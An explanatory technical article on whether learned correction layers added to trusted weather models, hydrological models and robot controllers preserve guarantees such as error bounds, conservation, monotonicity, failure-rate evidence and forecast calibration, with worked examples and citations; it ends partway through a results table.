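# Does adding a learned correction to a trusted model preserve its assurance?

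## What is a learned correction layer, and what does it mean to trust the model beneath it?

A learned correction layer is a component, trained on data, that changes the output of an existing model, controller or program. Suppose a physics-based weather model forecasts 20 °C for a town tomorrow afternoon. Its past forecasts for that town were too warm in similar weather, so a neural network trained on those errors subtracts 0.8 °C, and the public sees 19.2 °C. The physics-based model is the base model, and the network is the correction layer. Together they form the corrected system, which produces the number that people act on.

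The US National Weather Service has studied a correction of this kind for its Global Forecast System, which has long forecast temperatures near the ground that are too cold. In *A Machine Learning-Based Bias Correction Method for Global Forecast System Products*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on forecasts from 2021 to 2023 and tested it on the first five months of 2024. For forecasts three days ahead over the contiguous United States, the network cut the average error from −0.33 °C to −0.04 °C. The root-mean-square error, which weights large misses more heavily, fell from 2.16 °C to 1.76 °C. In the south-west, however, the corrected forecasts were too warm.

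Other services run learned corrections every day, and many of these are not neural networks. The Finnish Meteorological Institute uses boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. *Operational Machine Learning Post‐Processing of Short‐Range Temperature, Humidity, Wind Speed and Gust* (Hieta and Partio, 2025) reports root-mean-square errors 24–29% below the uncorrected model's. *Improvements to the post-processing of weather forecasts using machine learning* (Iwase and Takenawa, 2026) reports that boosted trees beat the particular neural networks tested at 18 Japanese sites, though for rain the paper's models were slightly less accurate than the Japan Meteorological Agency's own corrected product.

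### The additive form

The usual way to write a corrected system is

y = f(x) + g(x)

where x stands for the inputs, f for the base model, g for the correction and y for the output. In the opening example f(x) is 20 and g(x) is −0.8. To train g, engineers collect past cases, compute the gap between each observation and the base model's output, and fit g to those gaps. Adombi (2025), in *Scientific machine learning in Hydrology*, gives the same formula for river flow, where a network predicts the error of a physics-based streamflow model and the hydrologist adds that prediction back to the model's result. The correction often takes f(x) as an input alongside x.

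The Japanese agency's temperature guidance follows this pattern with a Kalman filter, a statistical method that updates its coefficients after each new observation by adding the latest forecast error multiplied by a gain. According to JMA (2025), the filter estimates the difference between model output and observation for temperature, but estimates the observation itself for rainfall amounts. The rainfall estimate uses nine quantities derived from the base model, only one of which is the model's own rainfall forecast. A second step multiplies the estimate by a factor, because the filter alone predicts heavy rain and strong wind less often than they occur.

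Even a correction of that sort fits the formula, since anyone can define g as the corrected output minus the base output. Writing the correction as a sum therefore does not limit the size of g. Any limit has to come from elsewhere, and such limits strongly affect which guarantees survive. A sum also does not imply a trusted base. In *REFINEPPO* (2026), a single learned policy repeatedly adds corrections to its own proposed action, with no independent controller underneath.

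### Where a correction can attach

The simplest place to attach a correction is the finished output. The base model completes its run, then the correction adjusts the result once and feeds nothing back into the model. Forecasters call this post-processing. The original output is always available, so a weather service can store both the original 20 °C and the corrected 19.2 °C, and anyone who doubts the network can use the original. The American, Finnish and Japanese temperature corrections all work this way.

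A correction can also act on the state of a simulation while the simulation is running, which makes it an in-loop correction. Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026), in *Batched NN 4D-Var*, do this with the Integrated Forecasting System of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A weather model advances the atmosphere in short time steps. If I stands for one step of the base model and F for the network's correction, the first two steps of the corrected run are

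x₁ = I(x₀) + F(x₀)

x₂ = I(x₁) + F(x₁)

The uncorrected forecast after two steps would be I(I(x₀)). This value does not appear in the corrected run, because the base model's second step starts from x₁, which the network has already altered. Subtracting F(x₁) from x₂ does not recover it either. To get it, the operator must run the base model again with the network switched off.

A third place to apply a learned correction is in the base model's parameters. Hydrological models contain parameters such as hydraulic conductivity, a measure of how easily water moves through the ground, and Adombi describes learned modules that estimate them from soil type, land cover and terrain. When such a module feeds a physics-based model, the equations stay the same but use learned values. Here too, getting the uncorrected output requires a separate run with the original parameter values, which is possible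 only if someone kept them.

Some designs use two of these places at once. *Physics Encoded Blocks in Residual Neural Network Architectures for Digital Twin Models* (Zia, Anjum and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which one network supplies intermediate values to a block of physics equations and another adds a correction to the block's result. In the paper's robot-motion example, the first network estimates the terms for mass and gravity, the standard equations of motion turn these into a motor torque, and the second network adjusts the torque. An engineer can read the torque before the adjustment, but it already depends on learned values, even though it looks like the output of a base model. Hydrologists sometimes go further and replace a whole component with a network. Adombi cites a case in which a network replaced the groundwater model in a chain of three physics-based models,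 which left no base output for that component to compare with.

The last place to add a correction is a controller's command. The result is a residual policy, the sum of an existing controller's command and a learned one. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, write it as π(s) + f_θ(s), where s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, π is the existing controller and f_θ is the learned correction. The existing controller can be very simple or elaborate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) adds a learned command to a controller that moves the robot's hand towards the goal in proportion to the distance left. To improve locomotion, *Residual MPC* (2025) adds a learned layer to a model predictive controller, which plans ahead with a model of the robot.

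An engineer can log the two commands separately at any instant and read off the base command, but can't easily tell from the log how the base controller would behave alone. All the earlier corrected commands led to the robot's current situation, so the log records the base controller's response to a situation it might never have reached by itself.

### Why people correct and do not replace

At least in weather forecasting, accuracy alone no longer explains why engineers keep a physics-based model as the base. Farchi and colleagues state that purely learned global models now match or surpass the best physics-based ones across a wide range of forecast lengths and large-scale measures, using a fraction of the computing power. ECMWF put its own learned system into operation in 2025.

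One reason to keep the existing model is that learning a correction can take less data than learning from scratch. Silver and colleagues built a simulated task in which a robot pushes a block to a target. Their hand-written controller assumed a friction coefficient of 1.0. They then lowered the simulated friction to 0.18, so the controller pushed the block off the table. After a million simulator steps, a residual policy had learned to compensate, while a policy trained from scratch for the same number of steps did not touch the block.

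Liang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning*, offer a mathematical account of the saving. Their argument turns on the Lipschitz constant L, which is the steepest slope a function can have. Suppose that a modeller approximates a function on the interval from a to b with straight segments and allows a total error of ε. In the worst case the modeller needs

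L(b − a)² / 4ε

segments, rounded up. A simple neural network also builds its output from straight pieces, so more segments mean more parameters. In their example the truth is cos x − sin x on the interval from 0 to 10, and the physics model supplies cos x. The network has only −sin x left to learn, and L falls from √2 to 1. With ε set to 1, the worst-case count drops from 36 segments to 25. A similar argument about slopes and training error leads to their result that the network needs fewer training examples.

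The theorem assumes that the base model's error is smoother than the truth. This is plausible when the base model captures the main trend, but it can fail when the model reproduces a sharp feature in the wrong place. For example, if a forecast puts a cold front of the correct strength 50 km too far east, the correction has to learn two edges as steep as the front itself, instead of one.

People also want to keep known physics. Farchi and colleagues present hybrid models as a way to preserve what the physical model can do while adding information from data. They point out that most purely learned weather models are trained without explicit physical constraints, which can make it hard for them to maintain all the balances of the real atmosphere.

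A team whose model has been through a formal approval process also has an obvious reason to leave it alone and put the learning in a separate correction. An older edition of NASA's software handbook, for example, requires project managers to use "validated and accredited" models and simulations when they qualify flight software. Under NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), each project defines the acceptance criteria and a delegated technical authority approves them. In weather services, a separate correction is useful because the base model changes often, and JMA has used self-adjusting corrections since 1996 to keep up with the upgrades.

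Caution is another motive, though a weaker one than it first appears, because the initial safeguard lasts only until training begins. Silver and colleagues wanted their method never to make a good controller worse, so they set the network's last layer to zero, which makes the corrected system start out identical to the base controller. They warn that performance may degrade once training begins if the part of the algorithm that scores actions is still poor, so they train that part alone for a while before letting the policy change.

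### The vocabulary of trust

Engineers have fairly exact terms for the reasons to trust f. Verification means showing that a program or model meets its specification. For simulations, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) page *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* describes it as determining whether the computational model fits the mathematical description. For example, an engineer verifies a heat-flow code by running it on a problem with a known exact solution and checking that the answers agree.

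Validation means comparing a model with reality to show that it is accurate enough for a stated use. The same engineer validates the heat-flow code by comparing its results with thermometer readings from the wall of a real furnace. The trade magazine Machine Design describes verification as checking whether we solved the equations correctly, and validation as checking whether we solved the correct equations.

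The validated domain is the range of conditions that the validation evidence covers. If the furnace readings ran from 200 °C to 900 °C, a prediction for 1,400 °C lies outside it. ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) lists where the intended use falls relative to this domain as one factor to weigh when judging a model.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, good calibration means rain on about 70 of them. Hydrologists and others also use "calibration" for parameter fitting, a different activity in which they adjust a model's parameters until it matches data.

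Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system has a stated property. The furnace's owner may have assurance that the code predicts wall temperature to within 10 °C between 200 °C and 900 °C, but not that it predicts fuel use accurately. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The owner might submit one to a regulator to argue that the furnace's controller will not overheat the wall in this plant with this fuel.

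The meanings of "verification" and "validation" vary enough between fields that working groups from several engineering societies have agreed to build a "Rosetta Stone" for them, according to *Development and Application of Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification Standards*. Meteorologists use "verification" to mean comparing forecasts with what happened, which engineers call validation. Machine-learning researchers use "validation" to mean checks on data held back during training. Cui and colleagues use "verification" in the meteorological sense and "validation" in the machine-learning sense.

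### Three things that "trusted" can mean

Someone who calls a base model trusted may mean that its code is correct, that its output is accurate, or that the whole loop in which it runs behaves well. These claims are easy to confuse, but in practice one can be true while another is false.

A program can solve its equations correctly and still forecast temperatures that are too low, because the equations poorly describe the exchange of heat between ground and air. Cui and colleagues attribute much of the Global Forecast System's temperature error to processes of this kind, so verification would not have found that error.

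Accuracy scores on single forecasts do not show whether a model can be trusted when its forecasts feed into later ones. Weather services use each forecast as the first guess for absorbing the next batch of observations, then start the next forecast from the result. Farchi and colleagues note that learned weather models with excellent forecast skill may still carry small inconsistencies, and that these may accumulate from one cycle to the next.

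For a controller, people usually care about the loop. The controller that pushed the block off the table ran exactly as written, and it worked on the surface its designers had in mind. It failed because of how it interacted with the block and the slippery table. Evidence about a loop has to come from tests of the whole loop or from a mathematical analysis that includes the controller's surroundings.

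According to ASME's *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022), the definitions should help people communicate the evidence that justifies applying a model in its context of use. A correction layer changes the model that people apply. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes a small learned correction on top of a robot policy that is itself a neural network, and it attributes any improvement to the combined controller, not to the policy underneath. The distinction also matters for assurance, because engineers gathered their evidence about f but deploy f + g. Which parts of that evidence still count, for which properties and under what conditions?

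## Which guarantees of the base model still hold after a correction is added?

A guarantee about the base model holds for the corrected system only if the correction meets a condition that depends on the guaranteed property. For example, limiting the size of the correction keeps the worst-case error bounded but does not ensure that a total is conserved. The conditions below apply to post-processing, where the correction acts once on a finished output. If corrected values are fed back into the model, errors can grow from step to step, and these conditions are no longer enough.

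### Worst-case error

Suppose engineers have shown that a temperature model is never more than 3 °C from the truth within its validated domain. They add a correction and clip it to 1 °C, which means that a line of code replaces any correction above +1 with +1 and any below −1 with −1. If t is the true temperature, the triangle inequality gives

|f(x) + g(x) − t| ≤ |f(x) − t| + |g(x)| ≤ 3 + 1 = 4

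The error reaches 4 °C when the base model is 3 °C too warm and the network adds another degree.

The guarantee has weakened from 3 °C to 4 °C, even if the correction works well on most days. The average error over a year of tests might fall from 1.5 °C to 0.8 °C, but a user who can tolerate an error of at most 3.5 °C no longer has a guarantee that the error will stay within that limit.

Without a clip, the correction has no bound, because a network trained on errors below 3 °C can still output 40 °C for an unusual input. Multiplying the correction by a small factor does not bound it either. *Beyond Appearance Shifts* (2026) adds a learned term to a robot's frozen policy and proves that the resulting action stays within λε of the original, where λ is the factor and ε is the largest size of the learned term. However, the proof assumes that ε is given, and a clip is one way to set it.

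Clipping a correction limits the harm it can do in each case but does not prevent it. Xie, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Residual Correction via Selective Deployment for Time Series Forecasting*, added clipped corrections to frozen forecasting models and measured the share of combinations of variable and lead time for which the corrected forecast was no worse than the original. On data about electricity load and oil temperature, a correction that was always on raised the mean squared error from 0.3962 to 0.4665, and only 8.2% of combinations were no worse. Their full method, which uses held-out data to decide where to apply the correction, lowered the error to 0.3780, but about a fifth of the combinations still got worse.

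Xie and colleagues also prove that a correction cannot make a forecast worse if it points towards the truth and is no larger than the remaining error. Forecasters cannot check these conditions when they issue a forecast, because the truth is still unknown.

Some guarantees limit error in only one direction. If a model never underestimates a train's braking distance, a correction of up to 5 m either way can make the estimate 5 m too short. Engineers can keep the guarantee by allowing only corrections that lengthen the distance, or by adding 5 m to every corrected estimate. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* applies a similar shift to a fast approximation of a braking model, so that it overestimates the reference distance with high probability, though the shift makes it somewhat less accurate.

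### Conserved totals

Many physics codes guarantee that their outputs add up to the correct total. Suppose a hydrological model divides a known amount of water among four sub-basins. A correction to these amounts preserves the total only if the four changes sum to zero.

If the network outputs corrections of +0.5, −0.3, −0.2 and +0.1, they sum to +0.1, so the corrected output contains 0.1 units of water that did not come from rain. If this happens at every time step, the corrected record contains 100 surplus units after 1,000 steps. Clipping at 1 does not prevent this, because each correction is well within the limit.

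The remedy is projection, which replaces the network's output with the nearest output that obeys the rule. For a sum of zero, this means subtracting the mean from each part:

g′ᵢ = gᵢ − (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Subtracting the mean of 0.025 changes the parts to +0.475, −0.325, −0.225 and +0.075, which sum to zero. If the outputs are depths of water and the sub-basins differ in area, the sum must be weighted by area.

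Clipping a correction after projecting its parts to sum to zero can make the sum nonzero again. Suppose the projected parts are +1.1, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.1, and no part may exceed 1 in size. Clipping the first part to 1 leaves a sum of −0.1. Dividing all four parts by 1.1 instead meets the size limit and keeps the sum at zero, since the sum is also divided by 1.1.

Fixed formulas of this kind can make a network obey conservation laws almost exactly. In *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) trained networks to emulate clouds and convection in a climate model, where four quantities must be conserved. In one design, the network computed most of the outputs, and fixed layers calculated the rest from the conservation equations. Violations fell to about a billionth of a percent, and the mean squared error stayed within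 3% of the best unconstrained network's. However, the outputs calculated from the equations had systematically larger errors.

*Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (Sha, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) applies conservation formulas to the output of a purely learned weather model. The code sets negative humidity and rainfall to zero, then adjusts dry air mass, moisture and energy in that order. The order matters because the moisture step uses humidity values that the air-mass step has just changed. The unexplained energy imbalance dropped from about 10¹⁶ watts to 10⁹ watts, and forecasts improved, mainly after the fourth day.

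Enforcing conservation does not always improve accuracy. *Hard-Constrained Deep Learning for Climate Downscaling* (2022) reports that it improved predictions in most tests, but warns that it can worsen them where the real data strongly violate the enforced relation. A correction can also preserve the total but get the distribution wrong, for example by moving 50 units of water into the wrong sub-basin.

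### Monotonic response

A model is monotonic in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. Suppose a river model's forecast flow rises by at least 0.5 units for each extra unit of rain. If the correction's slope stays between −0.4 and 0.4, the corrected forecast still rises by at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 units per unit of rain. If the base model guarantees only that its slope is never negative, any negative slope in the correction could make the corrected forecast fall, so the correction must also be monotonic.

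Clipping the correction does not prevent the forecast flow from falling as rain increases, because a clip limits the correction's size but not how fast it changes. With a clip at 1, the correction could drop by 2, from +1 to −1, between 10 and 11 units of rain. The base forecast rises by only 0.5 over that range, so the corrected forecast would fall by 1.5 units.

Engineers can limit the network's slope through its weights. Each layer has a norm, a number that caps how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. If the functions between layers never magnify changes, the network's slope cannot exceed the product of the norms. Two layers with norms of 0.5 and 0.8 therefore give a slope of at most 0.4. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, rescale the weights to keep this product below a chosen limit, then add a straight line steep enough to make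 the sum monotonic. CERN's LHCb experiment has used this design to help decide, in real time, which particle collisions to keep. In a corrected system, the base model takes the place of the straight line.

Enforcing one property can break another. In the four-basin example, projection subtracts a quarter of every part from each part. If each correction has a slope of up to 0.4 before projection, the slope afterwards can reach

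¾ × 0.4 + 3 × ¼ × 0.4 = 0.6

which is more than the base model's 0.5. Engineers therefore need to check every property on the final output, after the last adjustment.

### The test record

A base model's record in use can also justify trusting it. Suppose the model has handled 3,000 independent cases without a failure. If its unknown failure rate is p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. So the record puts the failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence.

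To see what the record implies for the corrected system, call the correction active in a case if it changes the output at all. When the correction is inactive, the corrected system gives the base model's output, so it fails only if the base model fails. When the correction is active, assume the worst and count the case as a failure. Then

P(corrected system fails) ≤ P(base model fails) + P(correction active)

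If the correction is active in 2% of cases, the bound is 0.1% + 2% = 2.1%, or 21 times the original figure.

The argument holds only if future cases come from the same mix of conditions as the old ones and the base software stays unchanged. An inactive correction must be exactly zero, since even a tiny change could push an output over a threshold. Earlier corrections must not have influenced the inputs. Engineers also have to know how often the correction is active, which is 2% of cases here. If they estimate this rate from 60 active cases in 3,000, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 2.5%, which raises the bound to 2.6%. Confidence in the total is then only 90%, because either estimate could be wrong.

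Independence is often doubtful too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a vehicle's successive decisions as at best approximately independent, since they follow from one another.

The 2.1% bound is pessimistic, and testing can tighten it. If the corrected system passes 59 independent tests drawn from the active cases, its failure rate in those cases is below 5% at 95% confidence. Those cases then contribute at most 2% × 5% = 0.1%, which lowers the bound to 0.2%.

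*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that divides the possible states into cells, stores corrections for some of them, and adds exactly zero everywhere else. For one simulated docking controller, the patch changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. It could still affect a larger share of cases, because a vehicle may spend much of its time in a few of those cells. Corrections to a controller also change the situations that follow, so its stability needs separate analysis.

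Temperature corrections usually change every forecast, in which case P(correction active) is 100% and the bound is useless. If the old records are detailed enough, engineers can rescore them under a stricter rule. Suppose the requirement is an error of at most 5 °C and the correction is clipped to ±1 °C. If the base model's error never exceeded 4 °C in the 3,000 cases, the corrected system would have met the requirement in all of them, whatever correction the network made.

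Engineers can also replay stored inputs that were not used in training through the corrected system. This works for weather, where the forecast does not alter the temperature, but it is harder for vehicles. As Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They also find that coarse records can support dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

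A team might argue instead that the corrected system is probably better than the base model and so deserves its record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how little this argument supports before anyone tests the new system. If the old system's failure probability is known to be p, and an assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse, the worst-case expected failure probability is

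1 − (1 − p)c

With p at 0.1% and c at 90%, this comes to about 10%, because the remaining doubt allows for a system that always fails.

Evidence collected before a change can still partly count afterwards. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving, where 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The vehicle's software stays the same, so this ratio does not apply to an added correction. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes reusing data from earlier versions of machine-learning components as likely to be infeasible, because the models are so hard to explain. The bound based on inactive cases avoids this problem because it doesn't require understanding the network.

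### Limits outside the network

Clipping can run as ordinary code after the network:

y = f(x) + min(1, max(−1, g(x)))

A reviewer can prove that the correction stays between −1 and 1 for every number the network could produce without looking at the network's weights, so the proof still holds after retraining. The reviewer still has to check how the code handles "not a number", a special value that some clipping functions pass through unchanged. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) similarly argues that engineers can verify simple vehicle safety subsystems by conventional methods if those subsystems avoid machine learning.

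Projection takes more care when several limits apply at once. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer that can enforce a fixed total together with a minimum and maximum for each output. The layer approaches the nearest permitted output in repeated steps. When the code stops after a finite number of them, the total is right but the minimum and maximum hold only approximately, so an engineer who needs a strict limit should leave a margin. *CAffNet* (2026) handles linear limits that vary with the input, which suits corrections because the permitted range around f(x) moves with f(x).

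A slope limit depends on the network's weights, so engineers have to recalculate the norms after each retraining. This is still far easier than analysing everything the network might do.

Training alone gives much weaker evidence. A common method adds a penalty for violations to the training loss. Grontas and colleagues note that such penalties don't guarantee the network will avoid violations in use, and according to Nolte and colleagues, certifying that a finished network is monotonic can take an impractical amount of computation. When Beucler and colleagues increased the weight of their penalty, violations fell but prediction errors rose.

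Test runs without failures do not establish a guarantee either. One controller studied by Kresse and colleagues had no unsafe outcomes in 1,000 simulated runs, yet formal analysis found a possible violation after three time steps. The runs may have missed a rare failure, or the analysis may have been too cautious.

### What tight limits cost

A limit tight enough to protect the guarantee may remove the benefit of the correction. If the correction is clipped to 1 °C, a forecast that is 3 °C wrong will still be at least 2 °C wrong, so the clip reduces the benefit most in the cases that most need correcting.

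Experiments give mixed support for tight limits on the correction. *Policy Decorator* (2024), which trains residual policies for robots, reports that a bound is essential for effective learning but that too small a bound can hurt final performance. *From Imitation to Refinement* (2024) multiplied a robot's residual commands by factors from 0.01 to 1.0 and found very similar performance. This is weaker evidence for tight limits than it seems, because a multiplier is not a hard cap. A network can compensate for a small multiplier by producing larger outputs, and the paper notes that output size did change.

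In one test by Xie and colleagues, clipping helped. They set the clip using held-out data. Removing it raised the mean squared error from 0.173 to 0.176 and lowered the share of combinations that were no worse than the base forecast from 95% to 85%. Too much caution, however, limited the improvement. On the electricity load and oil temperature data, a simple linear correction with a strict check left 97.9% of combinations no worse, but it lowered the error only from 0.3962 to 0.3941, while the full method lowered it to 0.3780.

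How much accuracy is lost by tightly limiting the correction's size and slope depends mainly on how good the base model is. The loss is small if the base model leaves only the small, smooth errors that Liang and colleagues assume, but much larger if it misplaces sharp features such as cold fronts. If errors like that are common, widening the clip to correct them would void the guarantee, so it makes more sense to improve the base model or to validate the corrected system as a new model.

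The table lists the conditions for a correction with no feedback.

| Property of the base model | Condition for the corrected system | How engineers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Error never exceeds E | Correction never exceeds c in size; the new bound is E + c | Prove that the clipping code works for every possible network output |
| Output never errs on the unsafe side | Correction never moves the output towards the unsafe side | Prove that the one-sided clip works |
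| Total is conserved | Corrections sum to zero, with weights where needed | Compute the sum after the last adjustment |
| Output never falls as an input rises | Correction's slope never exceeds the base model's minimum slope in size | Multiply the layer norms of the final weights and allow for later adjustments |
| Low failure rate, correction rarely active | Correction is exactly zero when inactive; add the share of active cases to the bound | Measure that share in representative use and test the active cases |
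| Low failure rate, correction always active | Base model met the requirement with a margin at least as large as the clip | Score the stored cases again under the stricter rule |

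## Does a corrected weather forecast stay calibrated?

In weather forecasting, the base model is usually uncalibrated, and the correction calibrates its forecasts. Assurance about the published probabilities therefore depends mainly on the correction and on the past forecasts and observations used to fit it. Glahn and Lowry described regression corrections of model output as early as 1972. The corrected forecasts are calibrated on average for weather like that in the training data, but calibration can still fail for storms, for several places considered together, and after an upgrade to the base model.

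### Ensembles, spread and sharpness

A single model run gives one temperature and no probability. To get probabilities, weather services run the model many times from slightly different starting states. The runs form an ensemble. Each run is called a member, and the standard deviation across members is called the spread. If 35 of 50 members produce rain, the raw chance of rain is 70%.

Raw ensembles usually spread too little. Sorted from coldest to warmest, 50 members leave 51 slots for the observed temperature: one below all the members, 49 between neighbours and one above them all. If the observation behaves like one more member, every slot is equally likely, and the observation falls inside the ensemble's range in 49 of 51 cases, or 96%. In *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, Lakatos (2026) found that only 58%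 of observations at German stations fell inside the range of ECMWF's two-day temperature forecasts. After correction, between 94% and 98% fell inside the equivalent intervals, depending on the method.

A rank histogram shows how often the observation falls in each slot between the ensemble's sorted forecasts, or beyond the lowest or highest. A calibrated ensemble gives a flat histogram, while one with too little spread gives a U shape because too many observations fall outside the ensemble's range. Opposite errors can partly cancel when forecasters pool different places in one histogram. Japan's global ensemble, for example, is too cold in the mountains and too warm on the plains, so a careful forecaster draws a separate histogram for each.

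Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A forecaster who issues the historical distribution for the date can be well calibrated without saying how tomorrow will differ from the same date in other years. Sharpness is the narrowness of the forecast distribution. Forecasters want the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards both qualities at once. If F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature of z or lower, and y is the observed temperature, then

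CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 when y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble with M members x₁ to x_M, this becomes

CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Suppose three members forecast 18, 20 and 22 °C, and the observed temperature is 21 °C. The average distance from the members to the observation is 1.67 °C. Subtracting half the average distance between members, 0.89 °C, gives a score of 0.78 °C. Lower scores are better, and for a single forecast the score is the absolute error.

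### Correcting the whole distribution

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) replaces the ensemble with a smooth distribution. For temperature this is usually a normal distribution, whose mean and variance depend on the ensemble mean m and the ensemble variance s²:

mean = a + b·m

variance = c + d·s²

Forecasters choose the a, b, c and d that minimize the average CRPS over past forecasts. Suppose this yields a = 0.5, b = 0.95, c = 0.4 and d = 1.2, and today's ensemble has m = 20 and s² = 1. The corrected mean is 0.5 + 0.95 × 20 = 19.5 °C. The variance is 0.4 + 1.2 × 1 = 1.6, so the standard deviation is about 1.26 °C. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean, from about 17.4 to 21.6 °C.

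A normal distribution with the raw mean and variance would have given an interval of 18.4 to 21.6 °C, so the correction lowers the bottom by about a degree and hardly moves the top. If the members disagree more and s² rises to 4, the corrected interval widens to about 15.7 to 23.3 °C. The base model still determines which days are more uncertain, and the correction converts its spread into usable probabilities.

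A distributional regression network replaces the two straight-line formulas with a neural network that outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its inputs can include other forecast variables, the station's altitude and the time of year. Training minimises the CRPS, which for a normal distribution has an exact formula:

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ], with z = (y − μ)/σ

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ is its density. If the observed temperature in the EMOS example is 21 °C, the formula gives 0.93 °C.

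The network's extra inputs can make forecasts sharper, but the calibration may not hold in new places. Lakatos gave 41 inputs to a network and to an EMOS variant that selects the useful ones, and fitted each model to all the training stations together. At those stations, the network's 96% intervals averaged 5.9 °C wide and covered 95.5% of observations, while the EMOS intervals averaged 7.5 °C and covered 97.5%. At stations left out of training, coverage fell to 92.7% for the network and 97.3% for EMOS.

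Both methods mainly fix a narrow ensemble by widening the forecast. Another way is to remove the errors that all members share. Inoue and Kawabata (2025), in *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction*, did this for the Japan Meteorological Agency's 51-member global ensemble. Using data from 2017 to 2020, they trained a convolutional network, which picks out spatial patterns, to turn forecasts on a 40 km grid into temperatures on a 5 km grid over central Japan. They then applied the same network to each member and tested the result on 2022.

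The average CRPS fell by 47%. In a calibrated ensemble, the spread should roughly match the typical error of the ensemble mean. The correction cut that error by about 1.2 °C but reduced the spread by only 0.1–0.2 °C, which brought the two closer together. The rank histograms also became flatter, both in the mountains and on the plains. Some of the gain comes from representing terrain height more accurately, which a simple rule can partly do. In one case study, adjusting the control run for altitude lowered its root-mean-square error from 2.9 to 2.3 °C, while the network lowered it to 1.4 °C.

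Forecasters also try to recover some of the sharpness lost in post-processing. Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, trained five network designs on ECMWF temperature forecasts for 2017 at 122 European stations and tested them on forecasts for 2018. They added a small penalty to the CRPS, equal to 0.006 times the width of the 96% interval. The intervals became 8.2–12.5% narrower, and the average CRPS improved slightly for every design.

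Coverage, however, fell by about 2% in relative terms. In one design it fell from 94.4% to 92.2%, while a calibrated forecast would cover 96.2%. Observations had fallen outside the interval about one and a half times as often as they should, and after the correction this rose to about twice as often as they should, even though the CRPS improved from 0.949 to 0.943 °C. A lower CRPS therefore does not prove better calibration, and a service that promises calibrated probabilities has to measure calibration directly.

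### Why extremes can be wrong when the average is right

Rare events barely affect an overall calibration check. Suppose the wind exceeds 12.5 m/s on 25 of 1,000 days, but the forecast probabilities of exceeding that speed add up to only 15 days, which understates the number of windy days by 40%. The check sorts all 1,000 days into ten equal-width bars, according to the probability that each forecast gave to winds at or below the observed speed. Even if all 10 surplus days fall in the top bar, it rises only from about 100 to 110, and chance alone moves a bar of that size by about 10.

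A separate check of the tail avoids this problem. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, require two things of forecasts above a threshold t. Observations must exceed t as often as the forecasts say on average:

P(Y > t) = E[1 − F(t)]

When an observation does exceed t, its size must also match the part of the forecast distribution above t. That part is

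Fₜ(x) = (F(x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

and the values Fₜ(Y) on those days should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, one strong wind in ten should exceed the level that the forecast gives a 10% chance of being exceeded, once the wind is above t. A forecast can pass the overall check and fail this one, or the other way round.

Wessel and colleagues tested three kinds of correction on three-day wind forecasts for 124 British stations: EMOS, distributional regression networks, and generative networks that output a sample of possible wind speeds. They set the threshold t at 12.5 m/s, which about 2.5% of observations exceed. EMOS looked well calibrated overall but gave too little probability to the strongest winds.

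Neural networks did not reliably fix calibration for strong winds. The researchers trained the same regression network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. All 100 versions had similar CRPS values and good overall calibration, but for strong winds some were reasonably calibrated and others were badly wrong. A service that retrains its network and checks only the average scores could therefore lose calibration for strong winds without noticing. It has to test strong-wind forecasts from the exact network it will deploy.

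One remedy is to give high winds more weight in training. A weighted CRPS multiplies the squared difference inside the integral by a weight w(z), which can be larger above the threshold. Another remedy is to add a direct penalty for poor tail calibration. The table compares Wessel and colleagues' results for each remedy with their results from training on the ordinary CRPS. The network figures are averages over 100 training runs.

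| Correction | Added to the training loss | Tail calibration error | Overall calibration error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.77% worse |
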